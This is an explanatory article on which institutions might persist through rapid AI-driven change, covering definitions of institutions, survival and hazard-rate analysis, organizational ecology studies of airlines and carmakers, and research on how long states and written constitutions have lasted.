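# Which institutions are likely to persist through rapid AI-driven change

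## What it means for an institution to persist

Institutional persistence is the survival of organizations, and of the rules people live by, through changes in the society around them. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have studied it for decades, mostly in the context of wars, revolutions and new industries. AI raises the question of which governing, legal and social institutions will survive, and in what condition, if it changes society within years rather than generations.

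Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The comparison is common. For example, Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, call AI a shock that "may be akin to the next Industrial Revolution". Because the definition concerns effects on society, a capable AI system that did not change daily life would not qualify.

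As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for making these systems reliably do what their developers intend are still imperfect.

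The same shock can strengthen an institution in one place and weaken it in another when starting conditions differ slightly, so the size of a shock does not determine what happens to the institutions it hits. Nagar and Eaves take an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population in the 1300s and made labor scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to cap wages, and serfdom there grew stronger, while lords in Western Europe did not, and feudalism weakened as workers gained power.

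### Organizations, forms and rules

In ordinary speech, "institution" can mean a single organization (the University of Bologna), a kind of organization (the university), or a body of rules (contract law). Any one of these can persist while the others disappear.

Definitions of institutions have rules in common. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines them as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions", which includes language, money, law, table manners and firms. The economist Douglass North describes them differently in *Institutions* (1991), as "humanly devised constraints", some formal, like constitutions and property rights, and some informal, like taboos and customs. In *Institutional Change*, he compares institutions to the rules of a game and organizations to the players, and many readers concluded that an organization cannot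 be an institution. Hodgson wrote to North about this, and reports that North accepted that organizations have their own internal players and rules, which makes them a special type of institution. Unlike other institutions, organizations have criteria for who belongs, principles about who is in charge, and a chain of command.

A workable definition covers both usages. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, or an organization that carries them.

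An organizational form is a kind of organization, such as the university or the guild, rather than a particular university or guild. Sociologists have had trouble saying what makes a form more than a label. *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) quotes one answer, that forms are "recognizable patterns that take on rule-like standing and get enforced by social agents". The agents are whoever controls the resources an organization needs, such as customers, regulators, investors and staff. *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms* (Hsu and Hannan, 2005) calls these agents audiences and defines a form by what they expect. Audiences usually value an organization less when they see it break the expectations for its form. A form therefore exists partly in people's minds, and it can fade if they stop caring how it differs from other forms, even while the buildings and payrolls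 remain.

People who agree on every fact about the League of Nations may still disagree about whether it persisted, because they may mean the organization, its form, or its rules and duties. The League's members dissolved it in 1946, so the organization did not survive. Its form, a standing organization of states, did survive and has been much more common since then, with the United Nations as one example. The League's rules and duties survived in part, because several of its functions passed formally to the UN.

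Rules can also outlast a government when no international body inherits them. North observes that the basic framework of formal rules stayed in place after the American Revolution, as did contracts made before the war. Merchants, for example, still owed their prewar debts.

### Four outcomes

A plain alive-or-dead classification hides most of what people want to know about an institution's future. Four outcomes are worth separating.

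*Survival with function intact* means that the institution goes on doing recognizably the same work with comparable authority. To test for this in international economic organizations, Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, requires at least one internal meeting a year and some progress toward the stated mandate. An institution need not be constantly active. Hodgson points out that the British monarchy still exists when the whole royal family is asleep, because its powers remain, but he adds that powers may lapse if nobody exercises them often enough.

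*Survival by reinvention* means that an institution lasts by changing what it does. The World Bank began as a lender for postwar reconstruction, but the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Europe, largely took over that work. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, describes the Bank of the 1950s as active but narrow, mostly approving loans for infrastructure and energy projects. George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, turned it into a development institution with economic research at the center of its lending. The Economic Community of West African States changed even more. Its members founded it in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it achieved little in trade. In 1990 it moved into security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and Gray reports that observers widely regard its peacekeeping structure as the most effective in Africa.

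*Hollow survival* means that an institution keeps its name and legal existence but no longer does its work or holds its power. Gray uses the term "zombies" for international organizations in roughly this condition, which keep their offices open and continue some activity but make little progress toward their goals. Zombies make up nearly 38 percent of her sample of economic organizations since 1950. Rules can also survive in name only. A speed limit that drivers ignore is still on the books, but Hodgson would deny that it is a rule, because a law becomes a rule only when people customarily follow it.

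*Ending* means that the institution ceases to exist, whether or not something else takes up its work.

These outcomes can overlap. The British House of Lords, which Mahoney and Thelen discuss in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, grew out of informal meetings that English kings held with great landowners in the 1200s. By the early 1800s it was a hereditary chamber at the center of British politics. It still sits, but since 1911 it has only been able to delay most legislation, which it could previously block. The House of Lords has been reinvented and partly hollowed out, so anyone who codes it as a single outcome has to decide which change matters more.

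Hollow survival is also hard to tell from dormancy while it is happening. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organization, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012. Gray argues that an organization doing almost nothing can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory at low cost, in case political conditions change. She proposes tracking meetings and outputs separately, over several periods, and comparing them with the organization's own past record. This helps with diagnosis, but it only measures activity, and a busy organization may still produce nothing of value.

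### Ways of ending

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, uses the categories of international law to sort the ways organizations end into five types. She devised these types for organizations that states create by treaty, but most also apply to companies, agencies and universities.

| Way of ending | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | The members agree to close the organization | The Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
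| Expiry | The founding document runs out and nobody renews it | The European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |
| Merger or absorption | Two organizations form a new one, or one takes in the other | Two European space organizations became the European Space Agency, 1975 |
| Succession | The organization ends and another formally takes over its functions | The League of Nations and the United Nations, 1946 |
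| Disuse (in law, desuetude) | Activity stops, with no formal act of closure | The Conference of Independent African States, after 1963 |

Two of these types, succession and reinvention, are hard to count separately because they overlap. Lawyers treat a body that changes its name or moves its headquarters, with minor changes to its members or mandate, as the same body, as when the Union of American Republics became the Organization of American States in 1948. If its mandate or membership changes deeply, they say the first organization has ended. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation was set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. It had less to do once the aid ran out, and in 1961 it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with a much wider remit. Gray presents this as one organization adapting, but under Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's test, the new mandate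 could make it a death followed by a succession. Both readings are valid, but anyone compiling a dataset has to pick one, and the death rate will depend on that choice.

An institution that falls into disuse has no clear end date, so researchers who compile data on international organizations usually count one as dead after ten years without a plenary meeting or other visible activity. Judged by full meetings alone, the Arab Maghreb Union would have counted as dead in 2004, eight years before it revived. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni keeps the convention because most organizations that are inactive for ten years stay inactive.

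It is even harder to tell when institutional forms and bodies of rules end, since they have no members who can vote to close them. A rule without an organization behind it disappears only when it stops affecting what people do, and nobody records the date. This is one reason the statistics on persistence overwhelmingly cover organizations, and the evidence on customs and legal traditions is mostly historical narrative.

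### The survival function and the hazard rate

Statisticians describe lifespans with two linked quantities. Let T be the total lifespan of an institution. The survival function S(t) is the probability that it lasts beyond age t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

For a group of institutions founded at the same time, S(t) is the share expected to still exist at age t. It starts at 1 and never rises.

The hazard rate is the chance that something still in existence ends in the next short period. With yearly data, it is the number of endings in a year divided by the number of institutions in existence when the year began. In continuous time, Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives it as

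λ(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the probability density of lifespans, or roughly how thickly endings cluster around age t. Dividing by S(t) restricts attention to institutions that have got that far. Each quantity determines the other, because survival decays exponentially in the hazard accumulated so far:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

If the hazard is a constant k, this reduces to S(t) = e^(−kt).

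Suppose every organization in a group has a 5% chance of ending each year, whatever its age. About 90% remain after two years, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, remain after ten. Half have ended after roughly thirteen and a half years, and about 8% are left after fifty. (A 5% annual chance of ending corresponds to a continuous hazard rate of about 0.051 per year.) When the hazard is constant, age doesn't help predict how much longer an organization will last, so one that has already lasted ten years has the same 60% chance of lasting ten more as a new one. Real groups often depart from this pattern, and some show the Lindy effect, in which organizations that have lasted longer tend to have more years left.

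The possible effect of rapid change can be expressed as a change in the hazard rate. If a group of institutions has a yearly hazard of 1%, about 90% of them would normally survive a decade. If AI raised the hazard to 5% for those ten years, about 60% would survive. The normal hazard can be estimated from the historical record, but estimating the hazard under AI also requires an argument about how far AI resembles past disruptions.

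These quantities also depend on what counts as the end of an institution. It could be legal extinction, loss of function, or whichever comes first, and the same group of institutions will have a different survival curve under each definition. An institution that lost its function at age 30 and legally closed at age 90 has a lifespan of 90 years under the first definition and 30 under the other two.

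### Unfinished lifespans and missing failures

Most of the institutions people care about still exist, so nobody knows how long they will last in total. Medical trials have the same problem when they end while some patients are still well. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard term for this, censoring, which means that the observer knows how long something has lasted so far but not how much longer it will last.

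Ignoring censored cases, meaning institutions that still exist when the data end, produces badly wrong estimates of how long institutions last. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data on 561 international organizations, those that died between 1815 and 2015 had lasted 23 years on average. She warns against treating this as the life expectancy of international organizations, because the average leaves out the 343 that still existed in 2015, which might last for centuries.

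The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which lets each case count for as long as someone was observing it. At every age at which an ending occurs, the analyst multiplies the running survival estimate by the fraction that got through:

S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number still under observation just before age tⱼ, and dⱼ is the number that end at that age. For example, if one of ten organizations closes at age three, estimated survival falls to 9/10. Two others are five years old when the data stop, so they leave the count without having failed. When one of the remaining seven closes at age eight, the estimate becomes 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77%. Treating the two young organizations as if they had reached age eight would give 80%, and excluding them would give 75%.

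The method assumes that cases that drop out of view are no more likely to fail than those that stay. Clark and colleagues give an example where this assumption is wrong, in which patients leave a trial because the drug is poisoning them. Similarly, a small organization that stops appearing in yearbooks has quite possibly stopped operating, and counting it as merely lost to observation would overstate the group's survival rate.

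Survivorship bias is the error of studying only what has lasted and mistaking its features for the causes of its survival. The literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War is large, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that surprisingly little of it compares NATO with alliances that dissolved once the threat had gone. Long-lived organizations may well share certain features, but researchers can't tell whether those features set them apart without checking the organizations that dissolved.

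To correct for this, researchers in organizational ecology, who study how populations of organizations form, compete and disappear, search archives to try to collect the life history of every organization in a population, including small and forgotten ones. Hsu and Hannan report that careful searches often turn up hundreds of organizations missing from published lists, and that these often differ substantially from the famous ones.

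## What organizational ecology predicts about survival

Organizational ecologists collect these life histories to test ideas about why some organizations survive and others close. The sociologists Hannan and Freeman (1977) proposed in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* that organizations find it very hard to change their basic structure. The field grew out of this disagreement with earlier research, most of which assumed that organizations last by adapting to their surroundings. If Hannan and Freeman are right, and most of a town's shops sell online in ten years, it will be mainly because new shops have replaced old ones, rather than because old ones have converted.

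If organizational ecology is right, an institution's chances of surviving rapid change depend less on its plans for reform than on whether its existing structure happens to suit the new conditions.

### Why organizations resist change

Hannan and Freeman set out their full argument in a 1984 article, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. It starts from the claim that customers, investors and staff want an organization to be reliable, meaning that it delivers the promised quality at the promised time, and that they often value this above efficiency. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Air Lines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle service. On June 12, 1961, Eastern brought out an extra aircraft for a single passenger, and the news coverage more than made up for the money it lost on the flight. People also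 want an organization to be accountable, meaning that it can document how it used its resources and why it acted as it did. A hospital can't promise that every patient will recover, but it can show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures.

To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to do things much the same way each day, so it writes down its goals, standardizes its routines and gives people fixed roles. Hannan and Freeman call the result a reproducible structure. But people who have learned the routines and benefit from them tend to defend them. The teaching overview *Organizational Ecology* lists further obstacles to change from the 1977 paper, including the organization's past investment in assets, its decision makers' limited information and its internal balance of power.

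Structural inertia is an organization's resistance to changing its core features, relative to how fast its surroundings change. Hannan and Freeman argue that it is a side effect of the same qualities that keep organizations alive. Unreliable organizations lose support and close, so the survivors increasingly have fixed structures, even if nobody intended this. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) derived a theorem that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations join. The pressure toward inertia is stronger when organizations have intricate structures and when people inside them can't easily see how the parts affect each other. The theorem shows that these results follow from the model's assumptions, but data are needed to show whether real organizations behave this way.

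The theory applies to changes in four core features: an organization's stated goals, its form of authority, its main technology, and its general strategy for finding customers and resources. Other changes, such as a merger with a similar firm, should do little harm. A core change forces people to learn new routines. This makes the organization less reliable for a while, so its risk of failure rises even if the change is a good one.

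### When inertia becomes dangerous

Inertia is relative to the speed of outside change, so an organization can be safe in one period and in danger in another even if it works the same way in both. A ministry that needs six years to revise its core features can cope if its surroundings shift over thirty years, but if they shift over three, it will be poorly suited to them for a long time. This is the main reason to expect a fast change to end more organizations than a slow change of the same size.

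Both of the ministry's options are then risky. If it keeps its structure, the structure fits its surroundings less well each year. If it reorganizes, it becomes less reliable just when people are looking for alternatives, and conditions may have changed again by the time it finishes.

*Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) explains why reorganizing takes so long. When one unit changes its rules, other units' arrangements now break those rules, so they have to change too, which can affect further units. At General Motors in 1920, Alfred Sloan's plan for a decentralized company led to a series of changes in product policy, financial policy and coordination. Sloan later wrote that nobody could have deduced these changes from the plan.

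In their model, the total time an organization spends reorganizing depends on how densely its units are connected and how long each unit takes to respond. If one change forces ten units to adjust and each takes six months, the organization spends five unit-years reorganizing, even if the units all adjust at once. Units miss opportunities while they reorganize, so the organization's resources shrink and its risk of failure rises. The model therefore predicts that core change is most dangerous for organizations with densely connected units that respond slowly. Court systems and large universities fit that description better than restaurants do.

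### Airlines and carmakers

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory against a sudden change in the American airline industry. From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled prices and decided which airlines could enter or leave the market. Deregulation ended those controls on October 24, 1978. Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 of the 178 certified airlines from 1962 to 1985, leaving out 42 because they lacked data on their size. They recorded 62 failures, including takeovers, and 89 changes of strategy, in which an airline broadened or narrowed either what it carried or the range of other businesses it owned.

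The results contradicted the predictions that Kelly and Amburgey drew from the theory. They expected deregulation to prompt more changes of strategy, but airlines became less likely to change their range of businesses, and no more likely to change what they carried. Airlines that changed strategy failed no more often than others. Deregulation did not raise the failure rate either. More airlines closed after 1978, but many more opened too.

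This evidence has limits. Most airlines made no major response to deregulation, so the industry was inert in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever happened to the few that did respond. The study also did not cover some of the biggest changes in flying after 1978, such as hub-and-spoke routes and frequent-flyer programs. With so few changes and only 62 failures, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The data stop in June 1985, less than seven years after deregulation, so they miss later failures such as that of Eastern, the airline with the guaranteed seats, which stopped flying in 1991.

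*Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, 2003) is a much larger study, using records of all 2,197 carmakers known to have operated in the United States between 1885 and 1981, many of them tiny and short-lived. It includes 2,051 exits, in which a maker closed or left for another industry. It treats a carmaker as having changed its core when the midpoint of its range of engine power moved from one year to the next.

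On average, such a move had no clear effect on the risk of failure, but the effect varied greatly with size. The risk rose for firms making from about six cars a year to about one million. It rose most for those making around 2,600, whose failure rate was about 1.7 times what it would have been without the change. Dobrev and colleagues suggest that the very largest firms escaped this increase because they had the resources to absorb the disruption.

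A broad range of car models also protected firms. For a firm making 2,600 cars a year, a spread of 67 horsepower between its weakest and strongest engines was enough to cancel the added risk, but the average spread was only about 13. Struggling firms may be more likely to change course, which would make change look more harmful than it is. Dobrev and colleagues ran a separate statistical model that adjusted for differences in which firms changed and got similar results.

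Airlines and carmakers that had already made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again, and carmakers that had made more changes failed less often. Together, the two studies support the claim that core change is dangerous mainly for mid-sized, specialized organizations with little experience of change, which is a narrower claim than Hannan and Freeman's.

### How the risk of failure changes with age

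Organizations should become more inert with age, as their routines settle. Researchers disagree about whether this makes old organizations safer or more vulnerable, and they have described three patterns.

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed the *liability of newness*, the tendency of young organizations to fail more often than older ones. In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden (1990) summarize his explanation that people in a new organization have to learn their roles and learn to work together while competing for customers who already know the established organizations. Most of the studies they reviewed supported the pattern. However, frail organizations tend to close early, so a group's failure rate can fall with age even if no member grows sturdier. In the car industry, makers in their fourth to seventh year failed at a rate about 40% below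 that of similar makers in their first six months. Kelly and Amburgey found no effect of age among airlines.

The *liability of adolescence* is a pattern in which an organization's risk of failure starts low, rises, and then falls. Yang and Aldrich (2017) trace it to studies that found few failures in the first months after founding. The usual explanation is that a new organization starts with a stock of money and goodwill and rarely closes before using it up. A company with two years of funding is unlikely to shut in its third month, even if it is doing badly.

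The *liability of obsolescence* is a risk of failure that rises late in an organization's life because its surroundings have changed. In a well-known 1994 study of New York City credit unions, David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan found that older credit unions failed more often than younger ones of the same size. Obsolescence could explain this, but so could senescence, in which an organization accumulates rules and internal friction that would harm it even in an unchanging world. Faster change should make obsolescence worse, because the harm comes from a mismatch with the outside world.

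That difference matters a lot for predictions about AI, and the evidence for obsolescence is weaker. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, separated the aging of individual communes from the aging of the designs they followed. It found strong evidence of senescence in individual communes, but weaker evidence that outdated designs raised the death rate or that changing surroundings strengthened that effect.

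More than one age pattern can hold in the same population. *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012), which covers West German workplaces from 1975 to 2006, found that exits were much more common among workplaces five years old or younger. Exit rates fell to a minimum as workplaces aged, then rose again among older ones.

Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos, in *Founding Conditions, Learning, and Organizational Life Chances* (2011), showed how a single model could produce several of these patterns. An organization's risk of failure depends on its stock of resources, which grows or shrinks according to how well it competes for support. They call its share of the total appeal in its field its fitness:

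φ = A / (A + C)

Here A is the organization's appeal to the people whose support it needs, and C is the combined appeal of its competitors. Each organization needs a minimum share to cover its costs. Suppose that minimum is 25%. If the organization's appeal is 30 and its competitors' is 70, its share is 30%, so its resources grow and its risk falls. If its appeal drops to 20 while theirs stays at 70, its share falls to 22%, so its resources shrink and its risk rises.

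If an organization starts above its minimum share, its risk of failure falls from the beginning, a pattern called the liability of newness. If it starts below that share and learns enough to rise above it, its risk first increases and then falls, which is the liability of adolescence. However, this version of the theory could not explain obsolescence, because it was based on the assumption that appeal keeps growing with experience.

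*Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, by Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, drops that assumption. It splits an organization's appeal into how well its offer suits people's tastes and how well it presents and delivers that offer. Presentation and delivery improve with age, but tastes drift, and older organizations are slower to follow them. An old organization can therefore become steadily better at delivering something that people want less and less, until its share falls below the minimum, even if its competitors become no stronger. Le Mens and colleagues fitted a version of the model to American microbreweries and brewpubs and found obsolescence among the brewpubs.

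In this model, failures can come long after the change that caused them, because an organization with large reserves can run below its minimum share for years. A decade with few closures after a shock would not show that a group of well-funded institutions would survive it.

### Specialists, generalists and crowding

Niche width is the range of tasks, members or resources that can sustain an organization. Specialists have narrow niches and generalists have broad ones. A generalist spreads its risk, but it must maintain abilities it may not currently need.

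Whether generalists or specialists do better depends on how conditions vary. Freeman and Hannan, whose work Singh and Lumsden review, distinguish the size of the swings from how long each one lasts. If bad periods are frequent but brief, specialists do better because they can wait them out. If changes are rare but long-lasting, specialists do better when the swings are small and generalists do better when they are large. This theory concerns fluctuations around an average. After a permanent shift, such as a technology that makes old skills worthless, breadth helps only if something the organization already does is still useful.

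Competition also affects the value of breadth. When a few large generalists dominate the center of a market, specialists can do well at its edges by serving people the generalists neglect. Carmakers with a broad range of engines had a lower risk of failure while the market was fragmented, but a higher risk once a few makers held most of the market. Among airlines, specialists and generalists were equally likely to survive. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that regulation may explain this, since after 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted only specialists.

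Density dependence is the effect of the number of organizations of the same form on how often they fail and how often people found new ones. When a form is rare, people don't yet take it for granted, and each additional example makes it more familiar. Failures become less common and foundings more common. Beyond a certain number, competition for the same resources outweighs the benefit of familiarity, and both trends reverse. Researchers usually model the hazard as proportional to

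exp(−aN + bN²)

where N is the number of organizations and a and b are positive. The risk is lowest when N = a/2b. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.0001, for example, it would be lowest at 100 organizations. Dobrev and colleagues estimated a curve of this kind for the early car industry. They also found that firms that entered when the industry was crowded had a slightly higher risk of failure from then on.

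Density dependence has more to offer on universities or newspapers, which exist in large numbers, than on a country's central bank or supreme court.

### Legitimacy as protection

A rival group of sociologists doubts that survival depends much on performance in many fields. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt the structures their society regards as proper, and receive money, recognition and legal protection in return, whether or not those structures make them effective. A school, one of their examples, employs certified teachers and follows an official curriculum, but outsiders rarely check closely what happens in its classrooms. Meyer and Rowan held that such organizations separate their formal structure from their daily work, so that poor results don't threaten their standing.

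Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations in the same field come to resemble each other for reasons other than efficiency. Laws and funders require certain structures, managers who are unsure what to do copy organizations that seem successful, and professional training spreads the same ideas across the field.

Hannan and Freeman's emphasis on accountability partly overlaps with Meyer and Rowan's theory, but Hannan and Freeman expect an organization that performs badly to lose support and close, while Meyer and Rowan argue that it may last indefinitely. Some evidence favors Meyer and Rowan. In a 1986 study of voluntary organizations in Toronto, Jitendra Singh, David Tucker and Robert House found that death rates fell once an organization had gained outside endorsements, such as official registration as a charity. The international economic organizations that Gray calls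 zombies also fit Meyer and Rowan's theory.

The fitness formula helps explain why legal backing is so effective. If the law forbids competitors, C is zero and the organization's share is 100%, however little appeal it has. A court with sole jurisdiction over divorce is in roughly this position. But the model assumes that the total support available to a field stays constant. A legislature could remove the court's protection by cutting the court budget or letting couples settle their divorces elsewhere.

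### Predictions for a fast, broad shock

These theories were developed mostly for ordinary competition, but each implies something about a shock that reached most of society within a few years.

| Theory | Most at risk | Most likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Structural inertia | Intricate organizations that need to change their core quickly | Those whose structure already suits the new conditions |
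| Liability of newness | Organizations founded shortly before or during the shock | Older organizations with settled routines and loyal supporters |
| Liability of adolescence | Organizations whose starting resources run out during the shock | New, well-funded organizations, for a time |
| Liability of obsolescence | Old organizations whose supporters now want something else | Younger organizations that can still adjust |
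| Niche width | Specialists, if the changes are large and long-lasting | Generalists with at least one activity that stays useful |
| Density dependence | Organizations of rare new forms, and those in crowded fields | Organizations of familiar forms in uncrowded fields |
| Legitimacy | Organizations without legal protection or public standing | Legally protected organizations, possibly in hollow form |

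The predictions conflict most over old institutions, which are the safest group under the liability of newness but among the most exposed under the liability of obsolescence. Which prediction holds could depend on the speed of change. Experience and loyal supporters help an institution most while people still want roughly what it provides, and a fast enough change in what they want would cancel that advantage. The commune study gives only weak support for this, and it covers a period in which change was mostly much slower than the AI scenario assumes.

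The prediction based on legitimacy is probably the most relevant to courts, ministries and public universities, because they depend more on laws and public funding than on customers. It implies that many would survive in name but do little of their former work, so counting closures would understate AI's effect on them. If organizations in a field have copied each other's structures, a change that discredits one may also discredit the rest.

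None of the studies above tests a shock to a whole society. Deregulation transformed the airlines, but the banks, courts and schools around them carried on much as before. A broader shock would also disrupt an organization's competitors, which could make inertia less dangerous. In the fitness formula, if an organization and all its competitors each lose half their appeal, its share doesn't change. A slow institution is in most danger when something else can do its work and adapts faster. Its prospects therefore depend heavily on whether AI systems, or organizations built around them, can offer people a legal alternative.

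## How long states and constitutions have lasted

Most of the evidence behind organizational ecology comes from businesses. States might age differently because, unlike businesses, they make the laws and can use force against their rivals. Historians have dated the start and end of hundreds of states, and of nearly every written national constitution since 1789. Researchers have used these dates to test whether governing institutions become more or less likely to end as they age.

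### The aging of premodern states

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then leveled off. The study used data on 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from the MOROS (Mortality of States) dataset, and on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain.

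Luke Kemp, who helped build MOROS, explains the test in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team compared the actual distribution of lifespans with the exponential curve that a constant risk would produce. In both datasets, the risk was lower for young states than for old ones. The pattern held when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families fight over the succession or lose power.

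States age much less dramatically than people do. An adult's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A state's risk of ending rises for roughly its first two centuries and then levels off. A 250-year-old state and a 500-year-old one face about the same risk each year, which is why a few states have lasted for millennia. A headline such as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is therefore misleading.

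Lifespans alone can't show why older states were more fragile. Scheffer and colleagues suggest four possible causes: environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from most people to benefit a few. These can build up slowly, so that a drought or invasion that a young state would survive may destroy an old one.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming states in the Old World. In the simulation, a state's population grows until more people want elite positions than the state can provide, and the resulting crisis breaks it up. The first states start with few people and take about 500 years to reach this point, while their successors start with larger populations and last about 200 years. Only 30% of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbors annexed the rest.

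Kemp also cites evidence that some societies recovered more slowly from shocks as they neared collapse. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and their populations took longer to recover from droughts shortly before each one. The first farmers of Neolithic Europe show a similar pattern. Neither group lived in the kind of state that MOROS covers, so this evidence supports the idea that societies lose resilience but does not show that governments do.

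### Doubts about the dates

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that use coercion to take resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. The dataset's start and end dates reflect rough agreement among historians, who seldom say what they count as an ending. An end date may mark the collapse of a government, an economy and a society together, or only a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with the next. Rome's change from republic to empire can also count as an ending, though the Roman state could equally be said to have survived by reinventing itself.

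A single collapse can also have several plausible dates. The end of the Byzantine Empire can be dated to 1204, when crusaders sacked its capital and divided its territory, or to 1453, when the capital fell for the last time, a difference of 249 years in the empire's lifespan. Scheffer and colleagues dealt with this by using both upper and lower estimates.

Using a range of dates does not correct for states that are missing from the data. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not qualify as states. These include the Papal States and the Venetian Empire. By conventional dating, the Papal States and the Venetian Republic each lasted about a thousand years. Historians have probably also missed many states that fell after only five years or so, because such states often left few traces. Their absence would make young states look safer than they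 were, which could explain part of the rise in risk with age, at least in the first few decades.

The agreement between MOROS and Seshat is also weaker support than it seems, because Seshat was one of the four main sources for MOROS. The two datasets share some judgments about when states began and ended.

### Empires with a constant risk

Earlier research had not found that states became more likely to end as they aged. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analyzed about 40 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that their lifespans fitted a constant risk of ending. Kemp objects that this sample omits every empire after AD 600 and many before it. He has similar doubts about a study of 22 Chinese dynasties, whose lifespans followed a power law, which implies that the risk falls with age.

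Sample size can't fully explain Arbesman's result, although a small sample could easily hide a gradual rise in risk. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated Arbesman's test on a much larger set of empires and again found an exponential distribution, with a typical timescale of 300 years. At that rate, about 28% of empires would end in their first century and half would end by age 208. The paper also found that long-lived empires contract over the last fifth of their lives and short-lived ones keep roughly their maximum size, but that both collapse suddenly while still close to their average size.

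Part of the disagreement may come from when each study starts counting a state's age. A state usually becomes an empire only after it has grown, so a list of empires can miss its early years as a small state, when Scheffer and colleagues found the lowest risk of ending. Fragile states also tend to fall early, leaving sturdier ones in the group, so the risk to individual states could have risen with age even if the group's overall risk stayed flat.

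Over the next decade, unlike the next few centuries, how an empire's risk of ending changes with age matters much less than how high that risk is. A timescale of 300 years means a risk of about a third of 1% a year, so about 97% of empires would survive any given ten years.

### Written constitutions since 1789

Constitutions end far more often than states do, and researchers can date them much more precisely. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to identify every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, leaving out the United Kingdom. They counted 792 constitutional systems, of which countries had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82. The other 192 were still in force.

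A constitution counts as surviving a change if the country followed the amendment procedure in the document, and as replaced if it did not. The US Constitution therefore counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation, because the delegates in Philadelphia in 1787 ignored the Articles' amendment procedure. Across 92 features of the texts, constitutions before and after a year of amendments had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.53 for a replacement and its predecessor. Replacements usually change much more than amendments do, but they still keep a good deal of the old constitution.

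A new constitution often follows a change of regime, but either can happen without the other. About half of all constitutional replacements came within three years of a move toward or away from democracy. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 while its government stayed authoritarian nearly throughout. In Chile, the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980 outlasted the dictatorship, though with large amendments. Voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. Other laws can also outlive constitutions, as France's 1804 civil code has outlived more than ten.

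### Nine years or nineteen

Published summaries of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, give two different figures for how long a typical constitution lasts. According to the publisher's description, only half of constitutions last more than nine years. An otherwise identical description from the University of Illinois's Cline Center gives the figure as nineteen years.

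Nineteen years is the better figure for the predicted life expectancy of national constitutions since 1789. It comes from the book's *Conclusion*, which notes that Thomas Jefferson had proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years. In the 2007 paper's survival curve, which allows for constitutions still in force, half of constitutions remain at age 18 and 19% at age 50.

The lower figure is probably a plain median of recorded lifespans, which does not properly account for constitutions still in force. In an early draft from October 2006, Elkins and colleagues reported a mean of 14.9 years and a median of eight years. The 2007 paper's mean of 17 years may have the same flaw, since the paper's survival curve implies an average well above 20 years.

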